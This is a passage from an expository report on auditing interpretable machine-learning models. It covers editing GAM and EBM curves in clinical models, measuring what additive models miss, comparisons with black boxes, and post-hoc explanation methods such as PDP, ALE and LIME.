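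These short lists are easy to understand, but they leave out most of the calculation. A risk of 93% is about 4.9 higher in log-odds than the average risk of 8.9%. The six terms add about 1.5 of that for each of these two patients, less than a third. Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. A doctor could perhaps check that many for one difficult case, but this would not show whether the other terms are safe for other patients.

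A later study suggests how long a full review would take. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) built an EBM from 15,589 intensive-care stays at a German hospital. Two senior physicians and the model's developer examined all 85 of its terms in four hours. At that rate, the same three people would need about 210 hours, more than five working weeks, to review 4,456 terms. A hospital could review a model of that size, but it would have to repeat much of the work after every retraining.

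The German team found problems in 33 terms and removed 18 of them. Five of the removed terms were curves for a blood-clotting test. The reviewers noticed from the histograms that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so curves learned from earlier patients no longer applied. They also removed all five pairwise interactions because they could not work out what these meant for patients.

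Removing the 18 terms raised the AUC from 0.646 to 0.680. Nearly all of this gain came from dropping the interactions, since the 80 single-input curves alone had an AUC of 0.681. Removing the other 13 terms therefore barely changed the AUC, which suggests that a hospital can remove curves it doesn't trust without losing much accuracy. But the reviewers admitted that they tended to make up explanations without clear evidence, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have removed different terms.

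They had kept the review short by having software cut 1,423 candidate inputs to the 80 most useful before anyone looked at a curve. The same approach could shrink the 4,456-term model, but the software may discard an input whose odd curve would have alerted the reviewers, while keeping a correlated input that carries the same pattern.

If the model has to stay large, an auditor needs a way to decide which terms to read first. Average importance is a poor guide to safety because a dangerous pattern may affect few people, as with pregnancy among pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues also suggest ranking terms by the largest contribution each can make for any patient, which would bring rare but strong effects to the top.

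Lengerich and colleagues offer two automatic checks. One tests for a sudden jump by comparing how well the fitted curve and a locally straightened version explain the outcomes. The other looks for humps, where a curve stops rising and starts to fall. It ignores valleys because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle, whereas humps more often result from treatment. These checks would not have found the asthma pattern, because a yes-or-no input has no hump.

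### Deleting, redrawing, constraining and retraining

Once an auditor has found a harmful pattern, the developer can correct it in four ways.

The simplest correction is to delete the term. Each curve averages to zero over the training data, so removing one leaves the average score unchanged. Without the asthma term, patients with asthma get the same score as otherwise similar patients. If the model has interaction terms, the developer must also check every heat map that includes asthma, because part of the pattern may appear there.

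Deleting the term is not enough to make the model treat asthma as dangerous, as the doctors believed it was; someone has to redraw the term with a positive value for asthmatics. That value has to come from other studies or clinical judgement because it can't be estimated from the records, and the developer should document the source.

Forcing a curve to rise or fall is a more limited change. Wang, Kale and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never goes in the wrong direction. Suppose a curve should rise but has a height of 0.30 in a bin with 100 patients and 0.20 in the next bin, with 300 patients. The method gives both bins the weighted average, 0.225. For asthma, it would give patients with and without the condition the same value, which amounts to deleting the term. Developers can also impose the direction during fitting. *Interpretable Recalibration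 of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* requires points to increase as each organ's condition worsens. Correcting a single curve cannot help when two groups with different risks share the same value, as with the filled-in PFratio.

Retraining without the input can spread the pattern to other inputs. Suppose that asthma lowers the score by 0.22 and wheezing has no effect of its own, but 60% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 5% of everyone else. Because wheezing patients died less often than otherwise similar patients, a model retrained without asthma will give wheezing a contribution of roughly −0.22 × (0.60 − 0.05), or −0.12. The table shows each patient's score relative to someone with neither condition.

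| Patient | Original model | Asthma term deleted | Retrained without asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and wheezing | −0.22 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Asthma only | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheezing only | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

After retraining, over half of the false reduction in predicted risk remains for asthmatics who wheeze, and it now also applies to wheezing patients who don't have asthma. The error is harder to find because no curve is labelled asthma.

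Caruana therefore recommends keeping such inputs during training, so that their effects are visible, and editing them afterwards. He gives the same advice for race and gender. This approach works best when the original fit separates the inputs well. If asthma and wheezing nearly always occurred together, the wheezing curve might include part of asthma's effect, and deleting the asthma term would leave that part in the model.

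### Physicians who edited curves

GAM Changer is a free tool that lets people select part of a curve on screen and change it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how two physicians on the research team helped correct models of pneumonia and childhood sepsis.

In the pneumonia model, the team deleted the effect of asthma and replaced the sudden rise in risk at age 86 with a gradual one from 81 to 87. They also raised the curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. This last edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, or two additional errors among the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. Only 28 of those patients were in the edited range, so the edit changed the result for about one in fourteen of them. The tool also showed that women made up a disproportionate share of these 28 patients. An auditor should therefore ask for accuracy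 among the affected patients as well as overall.

The sepsis model used the records of 26,564 children to predict which of them would receive treatment for sepsis, so the outcome was doctors' decision to treat, not the disease. Predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, concerned that it would make children in this range look healthier than they were.

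Not every irregularity was an error. Risk stayed level over a wide range of raised breathing rates. The physician kept this plateau, which a straight upward line would have removed, because asthma and bronchiolitis often cause such rates in children who do not need sepsis treatment. Although many very low blood pressure readings were probably mistakes, the physician raised the predicted risk for them, accepting more false alarms to avoid missing a sick child. Wang and colleagues note that they might make the opposite choice in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms can do more harm.

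A 2022 paper reported that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model for use, but it did not measure whether the edits improved care.

Seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, also tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt than to those with a little. Several participants thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of them still removed the pattern, one because the company would not want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant would not change it without asking finance experts.

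Lenders already make such changes by other means. Two participants said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns so the reasons given to refused applicants would make sense. An edited GAM can still give true reasons, because it computes the score from the edited curve. But one participant worried that people could add whatever relationship they liked. GAM Changer records every edit with a time and a message, and an auditor should ask for that history and the original curves.

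### When a correction lowers accuracy

Hsiao and colleagues made much larger edits to their EBM of earthquake damage in Christchurch. The original model predicted less sideways sliding where groundwater was very shallow, although wet ground near the surface should make sliding more likely. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and just two of them had slid. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that the other sites had a type of soil that resists sliding, which the model had no information about.

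They replaced the curves for groundwater depth and strength of shaking with smooth curves that could only fall or only rise. For distance to the nearest river, they drew a step by hand. They also changed parts of three interactions that differed strongly from what the new curves implied. The effect on the test sites was considerable:

| | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
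| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False positives, share of all test sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| False negatives, share of all test sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. One site near a river had shaken strongly but not slid. There, the edits changed the combined contribution of river distance and shaking from −3.7 to +3.2, which multiplied the predicted odds of sliding by about 1,000 and turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the new reasoning is still better because it agrees with physics, and they call the loss of accuracy acceptable.

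A corrected pneumonia model could show the same loss on the test records and still be safer for admission decisions, because the care asthmatics received made them look safe in those records. In Christchurch, no such intervention altered the outcomes at the test sites, so the loss means that the edited model is worse at predicting that earthquake's effects. It might do better in another city, where shallow groundwater and resistant soil may not occur together, but only data from another earthquake could show this. Adding soil type to the inputs would probably be a better correction than redrawing the curves.

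### Predicting deaths under different care

The main objection to this kind of audit is that a GAM's curve shows what the model computes, not what would happen if doctors acted differently. The pneumonia model estimates the risk of death under the care that hospitals gave in the late 1980s. But an admission decision depends on the difference between a patient's risk at home and in hospital.

A simplified example shows how far apart these can be. The risk observed in a group is

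share treated × risk if treated + share untreated × risk if untreated

Suppose that 90% of asthmatics receive intensive care and 5% of them die, while 30% of untreated asthmatics die. The observed death rate for asthmatics is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, below the average of 10.9% for all patients. A model trained on these records would rank asthmatics as safer than average, although going without treatment would multiply their risk by six. Deleting the asthma term would raise their predicted risk to about the average, still far below the 30% for untreated asthmatics. Real records are harder to interpret, because doctors don't choose at random whom to treat.

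Whether the 7.5% is an error depends on how the prediction is used. Caruana notes that an insurer saving money for future patients would want the asthma pattern in its model, because it expects asthmatics to keep receiving good care. The same prediction is dangerous if a hospital uses it to withhold that care. An auditor therefore has to know which decision the model will inform before judging any of its curves.

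A related objection is that a reader could spot the asthma problem in the plot only by already knowing that asthma is dangerous. Caruana replies that people can question such a rule without medical training. That is true of asthma, but few people without training would be surprised to see risk fall when creatinine exceeds 5. Even the researchers needed doctors to explain the asthma pattern.

Experts can also miss treatment effects that do not reverse a curve. Suppose a disease carries a 40% risk of death without treatment and a 15% risk with it. The curve still shows a higher risk than average, as a doctor would expect, so nobody has a reason to question it. But it badly understates the danger of sending these patients home. Experts reviewing curves are therefore more likely to notice that an effect has the wrong sign than that it is too large or too small.

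GAMs at least let people see a pattern and question it. Researchers found the chest pain and lung disease effects only once they had a readable model as accurate as the old networks. The German reviewers found the change in the clotting test in the same way. Both discoveries required someone to look at the curves and know how the hospital worked, but the model did not have to be causal.

Post-hoc explanations can also reveal some errors in black-box models. When Hsiao and colleagues applied SHAP to a random forest and to XGBoost, the plots showed that both models often associated stronger shaking with less sliding, which made no physical sense. Unlike those models, the EBM let them change the responsible terms directly and see exactly what they had changed.

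### Clinical models from 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies of clinical EBMs describe models that hospitals are not yet using, and some show why a review should begin with the list of inputs. In *Accuracy is not enough*, Yagin, Aygun and colleagues (2025) built an EBM to predict sepsis in emergency departments and reported an AUC of 0.848. They read its curves as agreeing with medical knowledge and present the model as suitable for real-time decisions. But its inputs include whether the patient went to intensive care and whether the patient was alive 28 days later, neither of which an emergency doctor can know when the patient arrives. The most important input, a positive blood culture, usually takes a day or more to obtain. The model would therefore be unusable at the time of the decision, even though all three curves could look medically sensible.

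Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, took much more care over timing. They used 387,407 emergency visits to build an EBM that predicts admission from information recorded up to two hours after arrival. They excluded the diagnosis from the current visit, for example, because staff enter it only at the end. Their model had an AUC of 0.817, against 0.821 for a black box. However, the EBM predicts what doctors decided in the past, including any mistaken decisions. Şakiroğlu and Çolak warn that a readable structure does not make a model causal, and they call for a trial on new patients before anyone uses the EBM.

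Experts can also review a model's inputs before it is fitted. For a model of psychological distress among 288 Aboriginal mothers in Western Australia, researchers and health practitioners cut the list of candidate inputs from 31 to 20. Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) describe this in *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, and they too say that the model needs further testing before clinical use.

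*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a related model that has run live in a hospital. It is an early-warning system based on Cox regression, which adds up contributions to the logarithm of the rate at which patients deteriorate. About 60% of its red alerts were correct, compared with 16% for NEWS2, a standard warning score, although NEWS2 detected more of the patients who deteriorated. This shows that an additive model can be useful on a ward, but the reported benefit is fewer false alarms, not the correction of a dangerous curve. The clearest accounts of reviews that changed a clinical model are still the two from 2022, on intensive-care readmission and childhood sepsis, and neither measured whether patients did better as a result.

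## Measuring what an additive model leaves out

Reviewers can delete or redraw one curve of a GAM without affecting the others because the model adds up their contributions. This additivity also limits what the model can represent. If two drugs are safe alone but dangerous together, a sum of one curve per drug cannot fully express the danger. An organisation choosing between a GAM and a more complex model should therefore measure how much accuracy the additive model would lose on its own data, and whose predictions would be worse.

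### The additive share of variance

Let F be the best possible score for each person given all the inputs. Let G be the additive model closest to F, meaning the constant and single-input curves with the smallest average squared gap. The additive share of variance is

additive share = 1 − (average of (F − G)²) / (variance of F)

The share ranges from 0, where an additive model can do no better than give everyone the average score, to 1, where it leaves nothing out.

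The table works out G for two small functions. Each has two independent inputs that equal 1 for half of all people.

| Inputs | "Both are 1": true value | Best additive prediction | "Exactly one is 1": true value | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first function equals 1 for a quarter of people, so its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The additive model is off by 0.25 in every row, so its average squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance. The additive share is therefore two thirds, and the remaining third is the interaction that purification isolates.

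The additive share is zero for the second function. Among people whose first input is 1, half have a second input of 0 and a true value of 1, so the average true value is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 among people whose first input is 0. Both curves are therefore flat, and the model predicts 0.5 for everyone.

The additive share depends on the population as well as the function. If each input equals 1 for only 10% of people, the additive share for "exactly one is 1" rises from 0 to 78%, because only 1% of people have both inputs equal to 1. For that 1%, the best additive prediction is 1.62, the highest for any group, although their true value is 0.

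The share also depends on the scale. A GAM that adds in log-odds can reproduce "both are 1" almost perfectly. With the score −15 + 10x1 + 10x2, the probability is 99.3% if both inputs are 1 and at most 0.7% otherwise. No such change of scale helps with "exactly one is 1", because each input would have to raise the score for some people and lower it for others. An auditor should therefore compute the share on the scale where the GAM adds its contributions.

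### What the error means for individuals

Suppose the first input is taking a drug, the second is carrying a gene variant, and patients die if exactly one of these applies. The drug then saves everyone with the variant and kills everyone without it. A GAM's curve for the drug would be flat, and a reader would conclude that the drug made no difference. The GAM would also pass a simple calibration check, because it correctly predicts a 50% death rate both among patients who take the drug and among those who don't.

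Leaving out a rarer interaction can do serious harm without affecting the usual measures of accuracy. Suppose 5% of patients take drug A and 5%, independently, take drug B. The risk of a serious bleed is 2% for everyone except patients on both drugs, whose risk is 30%. A GAM fitted to these two inputs on the log-odds scale would predict a risk of about 5.5% for patients on both. Among 100,000 patients, 250 take both drugs and about 75 of those bleed, but the GAM predicts about 14. Its average prediction over all 100,000 is still correct, and its AUC is as high as a perfect model's because it ranks these 250 patients highest.

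### Estimating the share before choosing a model

Nobody knows F for real data, but an auditor can substitute the scores of an accurate black box. The auditor trains the black box, fits a GAM to its scores instead of the recorded outcomes, and computes the additive share on held-out records with the black box's score as F. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, the paper that introduces CALM, uses a similar calculation to decide which interactions to keep. An additive share computed this way measures agreement with the black box, not accuracy. It will be too high if the black box has missed an interaction and too low if it has learned a false one.

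Comparing the two models only on recorded outcomes can make the loss look smaller than it is. Suppose a perfect model could explain 10% of the variation in who defaults, with the rest due to chance, and the additive share is 80%. The GAM would then explain 8%, only two percentage points less than the perfect model, even though it misses a fifth of the variation that the inputs can explain.

The auditor should also list the people whose predictions differ most between the two models and look for what those people have in common. In the two-drug example, a good black box's predictions would differ from the GAM's mainly for the 250 patients who take both drugs.

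### Do additive models match black boxes?

The idea that simple models predict nearly as well as complex ones is old. Molnar and colleagues cite Hand's finding that, across a public collection of datasets, simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

*GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?* (2022) compared five models of the GAM family with six others on 12 datasets. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, the best additive model had an F1 score of 0.728 and the best black box 0.722. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found.) On a dataset about whether water is safe to drink, the best black box scored higher, 0.646 to 0.634. The models mostly ran at default settings, so the results don't show whether tuning would have helped the black boxes more.

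In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tuned seven GAMs and seven other models on 20 datasets, half for classification and half for regression (predicting a number). The other models included random forests, neural networks and two boosted-tree methods, XGBoost and CatBoost. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This conclusion still allows for GAMs performing worse than black boxes on some datasets.

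Results are similar in the fields that concern an auditor. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, found that interpretable models had AUCs 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points below those of the best black boxes, even when they used only 2.2% of the patient features. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, report that their neural additive model with selected pairs of features outperformed other methods in most cases.

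The largest recent medical comparison, from Ontario, is *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* (Habbous, Austin and colleagues, 2026). It used health records of 12.08 million adults to predict who would die within a year, and about 1% did. The researchers trained their models on 70% of the people and tested them on the rest.

| Model | AUC | PR-AUC | Average calibration gap (percentage points) |
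|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.926 | 0.256 | 0.22 |
| EBM, no pairs, 50 rounds | 0.926 | 0.230 | 0.59 |
| EBM, 15 pairs, 50 rounds | 0.926 | 0.249 | 0.21 |
| EBM, 20 pairs, 1,000 rounds | 0.931 | 0.268 | 0.08 |
| CatBoost | 0.933 | 0.281 | 0.03 |

PR-AUC summarises what share of the people a model flags actually die, across cut-offs from strict to loose. Random guessing would score about 0.01. The calibration gap is the average difference between predicted and actual death rates across groups of people with similar predicted risk.

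CatBoost was the most accurate model on every measure. With over 36,000 deaths in the test set, its lead over the best EBM is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead is small. When the researchers applied their best model to adults alive in January 2024, two years after the original cohort, its calibration gap rose to 0.08 points, the same as the best EBM's gap on the original test set.

The table does not show how much the pairs contributed, because the EBM without pairs had only 50 rounds of training at a learning rate of 1%. If each round removes 1% of the remaining error, 50 rounds remove about 40% of the initial error. This probably explains why that EBM had worse calibration than logistic regression. A fair test would give an EBM without pairs the same 1,000 rounds. Habbous and colleagues also lacked the computing power for a systematic search of settings, so every model in the table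 might improve with better settings.

### Tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons used boosted trees as the strongest competing model, but boosted trees no longer lead the benchmarks. Tabular foundation models are networks that developers train once on very many tables, often synthetic ones. A user supplies the training records with the new cases, and the network returns predictions without further training.

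*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 small and medium-sized datasets, found that foundation models matched or beat boosted trees on small data. By October 2026, foundation models had moved well ahead. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranks 37 methods on TabArena by Elo rating. The top foundation model, TabFM, is rated 1,883, and the top boosted-tree entry, a tuned combination of LightGBM models, is rated 1,483. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point gap means the higher-rated method should win about ten of eleven comparisons. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports a win rate of about 83% for the newest foundation models on another benchmark, TabBench V2, though trees still win on some kinds of data.

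A method can win nearly every comparison by a tiny margin, so a high win rate does not show that it is much more accurate. Even so, the general claim that GAMs match the best black boxes is out of date. The older studies support only the narrower claim that GAMs with a few pairwise interactions often come close to boosted trees. An organisation can test a foundation model and an EBM on its own records to find out how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the EBM. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists EBMs among the methods that TabArena evaluates on the same data splits, so such comparisons are already practical.

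*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) makes a foundation model easier to inspect by replacing its final layer with a formula that computes each prediction as a weighted average of the training outcomes. On 55 datasets, the modified model performed about as well as existing foundation models. A doctor could see how much each past patient counted toward a prediction, but not which of the patients' characteristics mattered, because an uninterpretable network still computes how similar patients are. The paper also describes GAMformer, a foundation model that outputs a GAM's shape functions directly.

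### Accuracy on unfamiliar cases

Benchmarks usually draw test cases from the same population as the training cases, but a hospital may apply its model to patients unlike any in its records. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a spline-based GA2M in both situations. On 300 ordinary datasets, without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification.

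For the harder test, they used an algorithm to search each dataset for the connected region that was hardest to predict, then removed that region, trained on the rest and predicted the missing part. They compared the GA2M with LightGBM on 22 regression datasets, using R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains. The GA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22, and its drop in R² was 0.247 smaller on average.

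Two datasets account for over 60% of that total advantage, and the median advantage was only 0.12. The result still suggests that a smooth additive structure can help where data are missing. This may not hold for EBMs, whose curves are step functions. The GA2M also included a term for every pair of inputs, so with many inputs the full model would be too large for anyone to read.

### The price of adding pairs

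Modelers usually recover what a GAM misses by adding interactions. With 46 inputs, as in the pneumonia data, there are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible groups of three. Choosing a few from so many candidates risks false discoveries. If none of the 1,035 pairs had a real effect, testing each with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 52.

Pairwise terms also make the model harder to read. In the CALM paper's GA2M of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven heat maps. When the hour changes from 8 to 10 in the morning on a working day, the prediction falls by between 257 and 430 rentals for the middle 90% of cases, depending on the other inputs. A plain GAM would have a single figure for this change, but it would be the same for working days and weekends, which have very different morning traffic.

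If a lender must state its reasons for a refusal and part of the score comes from a heat map of income and debt, the lender needs a rule for dividing that part between the two. Purification does not remove this need, because what stays in the heat map depends on both inputs together.

### Curves that change between regions

CALM (conditionally additive local model) avoids heat maps by switching between several curves for the same input. In the bicycle model, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the working-day curve adds 246 rentals and the day-off curve subtracts 122.

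The software first trains a black box, XGBoost by default. Then, for each input that interacts strongly with others in the black box, it grows a small decision tree that splits the data into regions by the other inputs, so that the input's effect varies less within each region. It keeps only the trees that noticeably improve the match with the black box. Finally, it discards the black box's predictions and fits one curve per region to the real outcomes.

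On 24 real datasets, CALM was clearly more accurate than an EBM without pairs on 11 and never clearly less accurate. It was clearly less accurate than an EBM with pairs on 11, clearly more accurate on one, and not clearly different on the other 12. CALM added about 8 curves per dataset on average, while the EBM with pairs added 14 or 15 heat maps.

These experiments also give a rough idea of how often additivity reduces accuracy. XGBoost beat the plain GAM on 12 of the 14 regression datasets but only 5 of the 10 classification datasets. The table covers those 17 datasets and shows how much of XGBoost's lead CALM recovered as the trees grew deeper.

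| Maximum tree depth | Lead recovered, regression (median) | Lead recovered, classification (median) | Interactions used, regression (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 37% | 31% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 49% | 41% | 9.6 |

Each extra level of depth roughly doubles the number of interactions a reader must follow, and at least half of the lead remains even at depth 3.

CALM does best when an effect switches between a few distinct patterns. On synthetic data where one input's curve depended on the signs of two others, a GAM had an R² of 0.476, a GA2M 0.711 and CALM 0.990. When two inputs combined smoothly, the GA2M did slightly better than CALM (0.972 against 0.958).

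In CALM, an input can also determine which curve another input uses, so changing it may alter the score in a way that its own plot does not show directly. In the bicycle model, moving the hour from 6 to 7 also switches the curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals. The plot marks such a point with a dotted line and an arrow but does not show the exact change. In a small study, 25 participants answered 54% of questions about the hour correctly with CALM's curves and 34% with a GA2M's heat maps. The researchers did not vary the order of the two models, so practice or fatigue may have affected the difference.

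### Images and text

Neither repair makes an additive model suitable for raw images or text. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (2026) that swapping two columns of a table loses no information. But pixels and words get much of their meaning from their position and neighbours, which a separate curve for each pixel or word cannot capture.

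Text contains interactions as extreme as the one in the second worked example. Two binary inputs can distinguish the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". One input is 1 if the word is "good", and the other is 1 if "not" comes before it. A phrase is positive if exactly one input is 1. If all four phrases are equally common, a GAM will rate each as 50% likely to be positive.

A GAM therefore needs another model to turn the image or text into named features. For a chest scan, these might be the number of nodules (small lumps in the lung) and the size and position of the largest. A doctor could read the GAM's curve for nodule size, but if the first model misses a nodule, the GAM will add up the wrong numbers. The auditor has to examine the first model separately, and it usually has no curves to read.

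### How researchers audited Sybil

Sybil is a neural network that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over six years from a single CT scan. Its developers used more than 28,000 scans from a US screening trial. Earlier studies tested its predictions in several populations, but only by comparing them with what later happened to patients. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) instead altered the scans and measured how Sybil's output changed.

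They trained a generative model to fill in missing parts of CT scans, then used it to remove and insert nodules. To remove a nodule, they erased it and had the model fill the gap with healthy-looking tissue. They ran Sybil on every combination of nodules kept and removed, which takes 32 runs for a scan with five nodules, to work out each nodule's contribution in log-odds. To test how location affects the prediction, they copied nodules from other patients into about 900 places per scan, roughly 200,000 insertions in all.

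The method works only if Sybil responds to the altered scans as it would to real ones. Two radiologists tried to tell 20 repaired pieces of tissue from 20 untouched ones and were right 57% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the test was small, so even if both radiologists judged all 40 pieces, their true success rate could plausibly have been as high as two thirds.

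In most scans, the nodules' contributions added up, and pairwise interactions accounted for nearly all of the rest. This is weaker evidence of additivity than it seems, because a scan with one nodule always fits an additive formula, and a scan with two always fits once the formula includes their interaction. Only scans with three or more nodules test whether pairwise interactions are enough. The result also doesn't make Sybil a GAM, because the size of each contribution still comes from a network that nobody can interpret.

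Some of Sybil's behaviour agreed with medical knowledge. Nodules in the upper lobes raised the predicted risk more than the same nodules lower down, as in established clinical risk models. Other findings were alarming:

- Sybil responded less to malignant nodules near the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually starts. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that the way the network handles the borders of an image is responsible.
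- In many confirmed cancer cases, the nodules contributed almost nothing to the predicted risk, which came from the rest of the scan. In one missed cancer, they accounted for only 11% of it.
- For one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes stuck to the chest. In another scan, Sybil reacted to what looked like metal snaps on a hospital gown.

The electrodes play the same role in these images as asthma does in the pneumonia data. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that Sybil had learned to associate them with seriously ill patients. The examples prove that such errors occur but don't establish how many patients they affect, which a hospital would need to know to decide whether Sybil is safe to use.

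The audit needed only Sybil's outputs, so the same method could work on commercial products whose developers keep them secret. But it relied on a second opaque model to repair the scans, and Sobieski and colleagues found that this model performed poorly on unusually large nodules. They also had to think of removing nodules and attention regions, so the audit would have missed any error tied to something they didn't think to alter.

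Correcting Sybil's faults is harder than finding them. In a GAM, a developer could delete a term for electrodes in seconds. Sybil has no such term, so its developers would have to retrain it, perhaps on scans with the electrodes erased, and then repeat the audit to check whether it had learned a different shortcut.

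## Explaining a black box after training

To audit Sybil, researchers had to build a second model that could alter CT scans convincingly. The same approach is much easier with tabular data, because anyone with access to the model can change a number in a column and run the model again. Partial dependence plots, accumulated local effects, LIME and SHAP all work this way. They differ in which values they change, what they replace those values with and how they summarise the results, so they can produce different explanations of the same model.

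### Partial dependence plots

Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot (PDP) in 2001. To find the height of the curve for age at 60, the software sets age to 60 in every record, leaves all the other columns alone, runs the model on each altered record and averages the predictions. It then does the same for other ages. For input j and value v,

PDP(v) = (1/n) × the sum over all n records of f(v, that record's other inputs)

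The curve shows what the average prediction would be if everyone had the value v and nothing else changed. The user chooses the records to average over, the values to try and the scale, usually probability or log-odds. Molnar and colleagues advise taking the values from the data instead of spacing them evenly, since an even grid can include values that nobody has.

For a GAM, changing one input shifts every person's score by the same amount, so a PDP in log-odds is the shape function plus a constant. For a black box, Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up the centred PDPs gives the additive model closest to the black box, but their proof holds only if the inputs are independent.

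Averaging can also hide a large effect. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, raising x2 by 1 lowers the outcome by 6 when x3 is negative and raises it by 6 otherwise. Each case applies to half the records, so the two effects cancel and the PDP for x2 is almost flat. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which plot a separate line for each record, reveal the effect because half the lines rise and half fall.

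### Accumulated local effects

A partial dependence plot (PDP) for age gives every age to every record, so it includes predictions for 20-year-olds with 30 years of credit history. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most such combinations by changing each person's age only slightly. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016; journal version by Apley and Zhu, 2020) describes the method.

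1. The software divides the input's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of records in each.
2. For each record in an interval, it runs the model with the input at the interval's lower edge and again at its upper edge, and takes the difference.
3. It averages these differences within each interval.
4. It adds up the averages from left to right and shifts the resulting curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

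The ALE curve shows how the prediction responds to small changes around each input value among people who already have roughly that value. The main choice is how many intervals to divide the input into. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which plots effects on a patient's rate of an event, uses 20. Wide intervals blur sharp jumps, while narrow ones leave few records to average in each. ALE needs two model runs per record regardless of the number of intervals, while a PDP with 50 values needs 50.

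Apley tested PDPs and ALE plots on 200 simulated records in which x2 was nearly equal to x1 and the outcome was x1 + x2². The black box was a regression tree with 100 leaves. At low values of x1, the PDP was much too high because it averaged in predictions for combinations of low x1 and high x2, where the tree had no training data. The ALE curve stayed close to the correct straight line. Neural networks trained on 50 new sets of noisy data gave accurate ALE curves every time, but many of their PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful.

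Averaging the model's predictions for people who actually have each value would be a simpler way to avoid unrealistic records, but it would mix the two effects in Apley's example, because people with a high x1 also have a high x2. ALE subtracts one run's prediction from the other's for each record, which cancels the x2² term because it is the same in both runs.

ALE curves are harder to interpret when correlated inputs interact. Suppose a model computes x1 times x2, where both inputs follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ. The PDP for x1 is flat, but the ALE curve is ρ(x1² − 1)/2. If ρ is positive, this curve is U-shaped because x2 tends to have the same sign as x1, so raising x1 tends to lower the prediction when x1 is negative and raise it when x1 is positive. Apley doubts that either curve means much on its own when the interaction is this strong.

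### LIME

LIME explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe four steps:

1. Generate many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a document.
2. Run the black box on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
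4. Select at most K inputs and fit a weighted linear model to the black box's outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The coefficients define the linear formula that best approximates the black box near this case. The user has to decide how to describe the case, how to measure distance, how many copies to make, and what σ and K should be. The copies are also random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in the explanation.

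The width σ matters because "near" has no natural definition. Suppose a black box's risk score is lowest at a blood pressure of 120 and rises by 0.01 for each point above or below that. For a patient at 125, copies spread evenly between 120 and 130 give a slope of 0.01 per point, but copies spread evenly between 105 and 145 give a slope of 0.0037, because some lie below 120, where the score falls as blood pressure rises.

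A slope is also different from a contribution, so Selbæk and Hammer multiply the slope by the patient's distance from the average to get one. If the average blood pressure is 115, the first slope gives this patient a contribution of +0.10, although the model scores 115 and 125 identically. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too nonlinear near a case for any linear explanation to be faithful, and suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the altered copies.

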